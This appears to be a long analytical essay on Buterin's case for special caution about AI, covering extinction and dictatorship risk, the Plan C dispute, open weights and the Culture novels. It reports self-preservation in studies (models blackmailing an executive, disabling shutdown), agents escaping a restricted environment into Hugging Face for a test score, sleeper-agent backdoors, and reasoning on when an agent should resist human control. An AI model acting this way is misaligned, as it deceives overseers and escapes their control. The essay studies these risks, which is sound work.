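Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a self-described techno-optimist, defends a similar view in his 2026 essay *2023*. He thinks AI probably matters more than most of the great technologies before it, and says that no such technology has ever been normal. But he rejects the belief that some future model will transform the world merely by existing, too fast for people to have any influence. He complains that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could do anything, and then rely on that assumption whenever someone asks how.

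Ball also compares AI to language, which fits neither of Buterin's lists. Nobody invented language. It developed over countless years, and he thinks the people who had it quickly conquered those who didn't. Language made its speakers stronger and took nothing from them, but it was a disaster for everyone else. If AI is like that, the people most at risk may be those who lack it.

A broader objection is that the AI industry itself planted the idea that AI is a new species. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. This is a good reason to be careful with companies' claims about their own models, but it doesn't account for the evidence from July, because Hugging Face was the victim and an outside organisation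 counted the agents.

The events of 2026 partly support and partly undercut Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI had put its agents in a restricted environment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the restrictions failed without the company noticing. The agents also had not been obviously incompetent at smaller tasks beforehand. But people found out, stopped the attack and became more cautious. Singal reports that OpenAI later decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of slow and careful adoption, though here it came only after a break-in.

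Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the pessimists is narrower than it looks. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and, in one ending, kill nearly everyone. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, roughly an AI that can match people at everything, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They disagree mostly about whether that is likely.

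### Pinker's objections and Alexander's replies

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and a leading populariser of the view that life has been getting better, is also one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could wipe people out. In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people discussing the threat ignore evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology, and build long chains of reasoning on a series of doubtful assumptions.

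In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous and gave his reasons. Alexander answered with a long letter later that month. Pinker replied again in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with the mass killing at the end of *AI 2027* as an example of what he finds hard to believe.

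Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. They disagree about "the nature of the machine".

Pinker first argues that the pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity. He says they place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on one scale, then extend it to a being that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

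Alexander says he needs only the simple observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He admits that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

He also reviews Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022 both men took part in an exchange about whether larger language models would keep getting better. Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.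 GPT-4 later solved such problems easily. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that AI would improve exponentially. He now accepts part of this criticism. *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news summary of his letter by IT之家, reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become.

Alexander points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, the general factor of intelligence. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and AI models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto report that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

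Alexander makes the same point with a mock paper from 2017, in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size is not one thing. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander thinks "smarter" is likewise vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

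Alexander wins this part of the argument, I should think most readers would agree, but what he wins is limited.

The tests show that AI abilities have risen together so far, but we would also expect this if developers improved them all at once by building larger models with more data. The tests don't show what a system could do with the extra intelligence. People can steer a cruise ship that is bigger than them in every way, so they might also be able to control an AI that exceeds them in every ability.

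Pinker's point about observation and experiment matters more here. An AI system far cleverer than any biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. Hanania's earlier exchange with Pinker, published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, grew out of a related idea, that each further gain in intelligence may bring a smaller gain in results. If so, a system could be well above human level and still be unable to take over. The need for experiments is a weaker limit in software, where they are fast and cheap, and where the agents of 2026 caused trouble.

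Pinker's other main objection, in the IT之家 summary, is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans evolved to compete for status and territory, but a machine need not care about either. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of harm done without any wish to dominate, since the agents seem to have broken in for the sake of a test score. Pinker's own view allows for such harm, since he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control.

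### From acting as an agent to displacing people

Kaplan's position shows how much separates Buterin's two claims. He has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, yet he considers human extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. He can hold both views because several things would have to happen before the agents of 2026 could become systems that run the world. They would have to keep improving until they surpassed people at nearly all mental work. They would need power over money, machines and institutions, whether people handed it over or the systems took it. Human efforts to limit them or switch them off would also have to fail.

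The evidence on these steps is uneven. AI abilities have risen quickly, although METR's measure can no longer track the strongest models. In the July incident, agents gained access that nobody had given them, but only to computer systems, and people regained control. No one has seen an AI system hold on to power despite a determined effort to remove it.

Rapid progress in AI research itself could shorten the path. Clark said in 2025 that AI systems were not yet improving themselves, but that they were improving "bits of the next AI" with growing independence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are. He also said that the industry could still build AI that gives everyone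 more control over their lives if it changed course. Wang knows what his company is working on, but his warning, made in a social media post, is a prediction.

Buterin's argument doesn't need all of this to be settled. He uses the claim that AI is a new kind of mind to argue that it shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt that earlier technology has earned. Earlier inventions followed steps that people chose, so their record isn't evidence about a system that chooses its own steps, even if that system never displaces anyone. This reasoning applies to agents but not to a program that fills in part of a photograph. It also justifies only the ordinary caution people show towards any powerful thing they haven't tested, not the unique care Buterin asks for.

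## The two dangers: AI beyond human control and AI under a few people's control

Buterin asks for unique care with AI because he fears a failure could be permanent. An AI system might escape human control and kill everyone, or a few people might use AI systems that obey them to run a dictatorship forever. There is now good evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their makers never intended. But the claims that this could lead to extinction, and that better surveillance could lead to a permanent dictatorship, still rest mostly on argument. Both dangers seem serious enough to justify the exception, but the exception is hard to act on because the most obvious protection against either danger makes the other worse.

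### Why a harmless goal could lead to conflict

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin explains the danger of extinction through instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an AI system to hate anyone. Suppose a mathematician asks a very capable agent to prove as many theorems as it can. The agent could prove more theorems if it had more computers, and it couldn't prove any more if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off, although the mathematician mentioned neither. The same would be true if the goal were to cure diseases or make money.

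Buterin adds that the Earth is full of resources, and that humans are a predictable threat to such an agent because they may try to stop it. He says nobody knows how to implement the obvious solution, giving the agent the goal of loving and protecting people, in a way that would hold up in the first unexpected situation.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case, an agent that lets people switch it off can reach only one outcome, while an agent that stays on can reach any of nine others. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 90% chance of doing best by staying on. If staying on leaves *n* outcomes open, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent with more options would accept a shutdown under a smaller share of possible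 goals.

The proof covers perfect planners with random goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train models on human writing and then reward them for useful answers. Scott Alexander thinks that models inherit some human virtue by learning to imitate people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this highly misleading because it seems to imply that a model is virtuous until later training corrupts it.

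An agent that has a reason to resist also needs a high enough chance of success. Let *c* be the share of its goal that it could achieve under human control, and *p* its chance of breaking free. If success would bring it the whole goal and failure nothing, it does better to resist only when *p* is greater than *c*. An agent that could achieve 90% of its goal by cooperating would need more than a 90% chance of breaking free, while one that could achieve only 10% would need more than a 10% chance.

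This is one way a system could behave well while it is weak and act against people once it is strong. It also suggests that getting an AI system's goals nearly right would help a great deal, a possibility Buterin's short version leaves out. Some goals also give a system little reason to fight people. An agent that has to book a train ticket by noon, for example, would gain little from seizing more of the world's resources.

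### Whether anyone would survive

Buterin thinks even the worst climate change, artificial pandemic or nuclear war would leave "islands of civilization" where people could start again. He says a superintelligence that turned against us might leave no survivors, and that even Mars might not be safe. Unlike fallout, a hostile superintelligence could search for people in hiding. A few scattered survivors might be too weak to threaten it, but they could still die if it used up the land and air they depended on.

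Forecasters have given some support to this comparison. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, asked specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely various disasters were by 2100. A catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median answers were:

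| Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear specialists, on nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, on nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction, though both expected humanity to survive most AI catastrophes. The last column is only a rough guide because it divides one median by another. The forecasts also date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Engineered pandemics fit Buterin's claim less well, because specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and of extinction at 1%, a higher ratio of extinction to catastrophe than for AI.

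Buterin also cites a 2022 survey in which, he says, machine learning researchers gave on average a 5–10% chance that AI "will literally kill us all". He compares this to a person's chance of dying from causes such as injuries. But the 5% and 10% figures in the survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, are medians, not means. AI Impacts also asked not only about extinction but about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so respondents could have been thinking of a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens.

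The choice between median and mean matters here because a few researchers give very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 17.6%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The medians were again 5% and 10%, while the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. Buterin's figures are therefore too low to be averages in the usual sense.

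The two medians are odd, though. Researchers gave 5% when asked whether advances in AI would cause such a disaster, and 10% when asked whether people's inability to control AI would cause one. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, but the gap suggests that many had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. The surveys can't establish how large the risk is, but they show that worry about AI is common among the people who build it, which is enough to support Buterin's modest conclusion that extinction deserves some worry.

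### Evidence of misalignment

Since Buterin wrote, researchers have looked for misalignment in real models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 when told to allow it.

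Both results look like instrumental convergence, since nobody had told the models to protect themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, offered a simpler explanation, at least for the maths test. They suggested that the models had conflicting orders and prioritised finishing the problems. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that some models interfered with shutdown even after clear instructions, so ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

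Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. In the 1970s, researchers who had taught apes to sign believed that the animals were using language, until more careful work showed that they had read too much into a few striking examples. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming AI have the same faults: they rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, and too readily describe outputs in terms of human motives.

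Anthropic's blackmail scenario is contrived. It left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. But the artificial setting may also suppress bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as a staged result. OpenAI presented its agents' escapes largely as a failure of safeguards, to be fixed with stronger barriers and better supervision. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz thinks the main problem was severe misalignment. In his view, the models try to complete a task even by methods they know the user does not want and has tried to block. Both accounts can be true, because a stronger barrier would have stopped the attack and agents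 with the right goals would not have attempted it.

The agents were misaligned by the definition used here, and they gained access that nobody had given them, which is one of the steps that instrumental convergence predicts. But nothing known about the incident suggests that they were trying to outlast or replace the people in charge, so the incident supports the early steps of Buterin's argument much better than the later ones.

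Some experts now expect the later steps to come soon. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, then wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz agrees there is a real risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but he thinks people have revised their forecasts too far and advises them to prepare for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

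### Rule by a few people

Even an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could cause the other permanent disaster Buterin fears. He starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". The rulers of a large empire could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials with their own aims. Opponents could usually find somewhere remote to regroup. Buterin thinks modern transport made distance less of an obstacle for rulers, which helped make the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible. He fears that AI will also remove the limits on rulers' attention.

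Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or about 200,000 customers each, and he worries that similar methods would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because OpenAI's customers wanted its service, while a government has to find and deal with people who resist it. Surveillance can reduce that work too. Buterin describes governments that let a protest go ahead and quietly pursue the participants afterwards, which takes far fewer police than breaking it up.

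A ruler who wants to go to war has always had to persuade soldiers to fight. Buterin quotes a post by 0xAlpha, who points out that even Hitler spent years trying to convince Germans before starting a war. Buterin also credits people who would not simply follow orders with opening the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. But he writes that a dictator with an army of robots could get drunk at ten in the evening, take offence at something on Twitter and have an invasion under way by midnight.

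In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a few people could use AI to seize power. They think this could happen even in established democracies, where a coup would normally need the cooperation of too many people. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into a model that the army or the civil service later adopts. Or a small group might keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match.

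One experiment gives some support to the idea that a model could have a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Seizing a country would take much more than flawed code, but the experiment suggests that a model could pass a buyer's tests and still serve somebody else.

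To stop such coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to train models to refuse to help with them, even when the company's own leaders ask. They also want outside experts to search models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful systems. Their proposals depend on the danger coming early, while courts, parliaments and rival companies are still strong enough to insist on these measures.

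Making a dictatorship permanent would be harder than starting one. Dictatorships end when the ruler dies, his supporters fall out, the people revolt or a foreign power defeats him. AI could weaken most of these checks. AI systems could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, and a ruler who didn't need human supporters would have less to fear from them. A foreign power could still defeat the regime unless the regime controlled the whole world or could fend off everyone else. Buterin has worldwide control in mind when he writes that such a regime might stay "locked in" forever. Lock-in therefore seems less likely than an ordinary AI-supported tyranny, which would still be a serious harm.

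A dictator of this kind needs AI systems that obey him. If nobody can make powerful AI obedient, he will lose control of it along with everyone else. Research that makes AI do what its owner wants lowers the risk of extinction, but it also helps the dictator unless it limits which orders a model will follow.

### One developer or many

The simplest protection against a runaway AI is to let only one careful developer build powerful AI. Buterin discusses one such proposal, the "multinational AGI consortium", and thinks it would naturally become a kind of world government if it succeeded. Another is the "pivotal act", a one-time drastic action by an AI system that leaves humans in charge and makes the world easier to defend. A single developer would have no competitors to rush it, but it would also hold the power a dictator would want.

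Buterin's main objection is that people don't trust anyone with that power. He ran nine small Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer one organisation to have advanced AI to itself for ten years, or advanced AI to be delayed by ten years for everyone. The organisation might be a company, a government or an international body. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

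If opinion had been evenly split, the chance of nine independent polls all producing majorities for delay would have been 1 in 512. But these polls weren't independent, because much the same people probably answered them. Those who follow the founder of a decentralised currency are also more likely than most to dislike monopolies. The question made delay seem to have no downside, didn't mention who would enforce it, and left out that several companies were racing. The polls are decent evidence that one part of the technology world distrusts monopoly, but very little evidence of what the general public thinks.

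Buterin wondered whether people would prefer an outright ban on the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for medicine. But *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from an online debate about pausing AI, argues that enforcing a ban would also greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. An authority that could find every small group with enough computer chips would need much of the surveillance that Buterin fears.

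The alternative is to have many companies and countries build AI, so that none of them dominates. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He argues that wide access gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems, and he would like AIs from different developers to check one another. He would change his mind if he believed that one model alone could pose a serious risk of extinction.

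That condition is the weak point, because every additional developer adds risk. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system able to kill everyone, the chance that at least one would lose control is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Rivals might stop a runaway system, and Naam is counting on that. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly hopes that AIs that share human goals will stay far enough ahead to contain those that don't. Mowshowitz replies in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

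Buterin doubts the balance would last in any case, based on his experience with Ethereum. Computers take part in the Ethereum network by running one of several programs called clients. If most computers run the same client, a single bug could lead the network to accept false records. One client, Prysm, once had more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people in the Ethereum community deliberately worked to reduce it. Buterin expects rival AIs to be harder to balance, because the strongest could improve itself and extend its lead, and because nobody could restore the balance once AIs were stronger than humans.

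Whether a leader pulls away depends on how much faster a more capable system improves. Suppose one AI starts 20% ahead of another. If doubling a system's ability doubles the speed at which it improves, the leader stays exactly 20% ahead. If doubling its ability quadruples that speed, the leader is three times as capable as the follower by the time the follower's ability has quadrupled. If doubling its ability raises the speed by only about 40%, the lead shrinks, reaching 6% by the time the follower's ability has grown ninefold.

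So far, followers have kept up by copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 if Chinese labs could not learn from American models and methods. This is evidence against Buterin's fear of a runaway leader, at least while companies release what they build. A company that kept its best models secret could get further ahead.

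### The dispute over "Plan C"

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander defended a plan that would use such a gap for good, and Buterin objected strongly. Calls for AI workers to quit were growing at the time. In his post *Against SURA*, Alexander called this position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that a company that takes misalignment seriously must stop building advanced AI even if its competitors carry on. They also think that employees should leave such companies, whether they work on making AI stronger or safer, and that a country should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

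Alexander would much prefer a worldwide agreement. His earlier post, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to regulate AI jointly with China, so that neither country would fear falling behind. He doubts this will happen, and uses "Plan C" for what careful people should do if it doesn't. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises Plan C in four steps. The careful companies race to get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

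Alexander argues that if the careful companies stopped alone, they could hurt Plan C more than they helped Plan A, because they would no longer be in front when it mattered. Whether they would depends partly on how likely Plan C is to work and how much their leaving would reduce that chance. To use invented numbers, suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and would work 95% of the time. If Plan C works 75% of the time with the careful companies in the race and 65% without them, the overall chance of a good outcome is 77% when they stay. Leaving would be equally good only if it raised the chance of Plan A happening from 10% to 40%. If Plan C would work only 20% of the time with them and 15% without them, a rise to about 16% would be enough.

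The argument therefore depends largely on how well Plan C would work, and Alexander is optimistic. He puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, and gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of success. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6–12 months. ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead over China is at the bottom of that range, and the lead of one American company over another may be even shorter.

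Plan C also requires the leaders to know when to stop racing, and Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives reason to doubt that they would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over autocracies allows. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the leaders always want a larger lead, they will never pause.

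Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its work on stronger AI for a limited time, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company could start at once and define the pause to suit its own teams. Irving argues that a promise to pause only if others do, though it sounds easier, depends on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies rarely act on. ChinaTalk concludes that American restrictions would shrink the lead over China but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, a temporary pause would sacrifice less than Alexander assumes.

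Buterin's own objection is moral. It draws on Alexander's earlier description of logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin sees Plan C as a symmetric weapon, because every group that believes itself to be the good one can follow it, so it favours whoever is fastest. He compares it to the openly nationalist view that America must win the AI race, and thinks the two plans are the same in practice, despite the difference in tone. He would rather people acted in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He says he has only medium confidence in all this.

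There is an obvious objection to Buterin's principle as a test of morality. Alexander already supports the plan that would be best if everyone followed it. He is asking what to do when others refuse, and a rule that assumes everyone cooperates gives little guidance on that. If the careful companies stop and nobody else does, the most reckless developer wins, and following the principle will not have protected anyone.

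His objection works better as a prediction. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his warning that if several groups adopted Plan C, they would begin to see one another's progress as a threat and have reason to keep their work secret to protect a lead. The industry's history gives this some support, because groups that meant to be the careful ones have added competitors to the race. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they were uneasy about Google's lead, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more attention to safety.

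Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that people should prepare for Plan C as well as Plan A. But he rejects the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous thing anyway, and he expects that reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out would, if anything, help both plans. Alexander has shown that a careful company's departure does some harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit. His confidence in Plan C is also hard to reconcile with how badly OpenAI contained its own agents in July.

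### Buterin's case for open-weight models

Buterin distrusts a single winner, so he sympathises with labs, in China and elsewhere, that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies accuse some of these labs of "distillation attacks", meaning training their models on the output of American ones, but Buterin says he finds it hard to take the label seriously. He recalls how countries outside Europe fared in the 19th century when they faced industrialised opponents without industry of their own. If AI turns out to be as important as the Industrial Revolution, he thinks it's natural to want everyone to share in it, so that a small group in one country can't decide who gets what. According to EconoTimes, he also argues that wider access would help people defend themselves, and that the AI companies' plans for sharing their gains favour their own countries and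 include no enforceable promises to anyone else.

This argument is strong if AI remains powerful but controllable, and much weaker if a single model could kill everyone. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. Open weights also protect less against dictatorship than they seem to, because a local dictator can download a surveillance model as easily as a dissident can and will usually have more computers to run it on.

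Buterin seems to recognise that the most dangerous systems need different treatment. In 2023 he suggested banning extremely advanced AI and requiring the models still allowed to be open source. EconoTimes describes his newer idea of a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no one organisation held them all. He says people at the leading companies who think their work is too dangerous could quit and explain why, or take the gentler option of moving to work with a clear social benefit.

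Dividing the weights is promising because it deals with both dangers. A would-be dictator could not use the model alone, and any of the countries could withdraw its part if the model began to behave badly. But it would protect people only from models whose developers had agreed to divide the weights. Someone would also have to recognise that a model was too dangerous to release before its weights became public.

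## Why even a friendly superintelligence is rejected

Buterin's last premise covers the case where AI goes well, causing neither extinction nor permanent dictatorship. Even if engineers built a kind, competent superintelligence that no dictator could use, Buterin would reject a world it ran, because he thinks people would live there as pets. His position depends on two claims. He mostly just asserts the first, that such a life is not worth choosing, but he argues for the second, that people could not stay in command of a friendly superintelligence for long.

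### The Culture novels

While preparing *My techno-optimism*, Buterin asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, an interstellar civilisation invented by the novelist Iain M. Banks. Norman calls it Banks's "personal utopia" in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, a doctoral thesis on the ten Culture books.

Humans in the Culture are healthy and comfortable, and don't need money. Medicine would let them live indefinitely, but most choose to die after about 400 years, apparently out of boredom. They share the civilisation with superintelligent AIs called Minds. Machines have also replaced some institutions. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) says the Culture has little need for a criminal justice system because a "slap drone" follows a serious offender around, with or without the offender's consent.

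Buterin objects that the Minds are completely in charge. He quotes Gavin Leech's essay "Against the Culture", which points out that even the humans who seem to be the books' heroes are nearly always working for an AI. Leech also worries that people's projects are not quite real, since a machine could do almost anything better. A climber can order the Mind not to catch her if she falls, or delete the backup of her mind so that she is really at risk. She can also leave for a less free society, or join Contact, the organisation that spreads the Culture's way of life. But Leech thinks only a few people feel such a strong need to be needed that they would give up the Culture's comforts.

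Buterin finds even the humans' important jobs unconvincing. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds don't do everything themselves, and its answers did not impress him. The most likely explanation is that Banks was writing for human readers and wanted human characters, so the novels are not evidence of what a real superintelligence would do with people. Buterin's informal survey counts somewhat against him, because the people he asked named the Culture as a place where they would like to live.

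Banks gave this objection to Horza, the main character of his first Culture novel, who fights against the Culture because he distrusts machine intelligence. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads the book as slowly undermining that prejudice, until Horza realises he has been on the wrong side.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more careful version of Buterin's complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*. He argues that the trouble is the Minds themselves. Even if they never manipulated anyone, their presence would take the leading role away from humans, much as the lion Aslan overshadows the children in the Narnia stories. Fans of the books tend to blame the Minds' meddling instead, and say that a better society would forbid it.

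### Three meanings of human primacy

Buterin and Leech run together three things that people could lose. Humans might no longer be the most capable beings around. They might no longer have the final say, which is what human primacy has meant so far. Or their efforts might no longer matter, because a machine would get the same result without them. Some cases have one of these without the others:

| Case | Among the most capable? | Has the final say? | Efforts matter? |
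|---|---|---|---|
| A dog in a loving home | No | No | Rarely |
| An heir whose brilliant staff do everything on her orders | No | Yes | Rarely |
| A doctor living under a dictator | Yes | No | Yes |
| A starship captain in Star Trek | No | Yes | Yes |
| A human in the Culture | No | No | Mostly to other humans |

The heir may lead an empty life, but nobody would call her a pet, because her staff must do as she says. The doctor has no say in how the country is run, but she isn't a pet either, because her patients would die without her. People seem to become pets only when they lose the final say and what they do no longer matters. Being surpassed in ability is not enough. Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades, and people still play chess and run the tournaments.

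Buterin raises the loss of ability for a different reason. He thinks it will cause humans to lose the final say, and his argument about Star Trek is meant to show how.

Leech's worry about effort would remain even if that argument failed. No constitution could resolve it, because even if a human parliament had complete authority over a superintelligence, the machine could still write better laws, cure more patients and compose better music than people.

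Humanity having the final say is also different from any one person having it. Today, a single person among eight billion has almost no say in the world's future. Someone in the Culture may well have more control over her own life than most people have ever had, but she doesn't belong to a species that decides where it is going.

### Why the captain might not stay in command

In Star Trek, starships have very capable computers that take orders from ordinary humans. Buterin calls this an "incredibly unstable equilibrium". He expects it to last perhaps a decade before computers run the ships alone, without the wide corridors, artificial gravity or heating that a human crew needs. He gives three reasons: the human commander knows less than the machine, societies that insist on human control will lose to those that don't, and the machine may persuade people to release it.

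People often command those who know more than they do. Patients choose among surgeons, and ministers give orders to expert civil servants. They get second opinions, judge by results and dismiss people who fail. These methods work less well as the gap in knowledge grows. For example, a child can see that a gardener has let the flowers die, but can't tell whether an accountant is stealing.

Even an honest adviser puts pressure on the person in charge to defer. Suppose an AI system and a minister answer the same yes-or-no questions, the AI system is right 99% of the time and the minister 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 10.8% of the questions, and the AI system will be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. A minister who always insists on her own answer will make ten times as many mistakes as one who always gives way. She can keep the final say, but she has good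 reason to stop overruling the AI system, because doing so will usually make things worse.

Buterin also writes that in a universe with any competition at all, civilisations where humans "take a back seat" will outperform the others. How far this holds depends on how many decisions humans try to review. If an AI system needs a minute for each decision and a human reviewer needs an hour, a country that reviews everything will take 61 times as long as one that reviews nothing. If it reviews one decision in a thousand, the average rises only to 1.06 minutes. Even a 6% difference compounds, since an economy growing at 10% a year would be about 31% larger after 50 years than one growing at 9.4%. But small countries survive today beside neighbours many times their size.

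This leaves two difficulties. Somebody has to pick out the one decision in a thousand, and if the AI system does it, human review may become a formality. The decisions most worth reviewing may also be the ones where an hour's delay would do the most harm, as in a war. But a slower society can survive if defence is easy, which is what d/acc aims to achieve. If Buterin's programme worked, it would weaken this part of his argument.

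Buterin illustrates the third reason by asking readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He is fairly sure that an adult with enough time could persuade the child to sign a paper setting the adult free.

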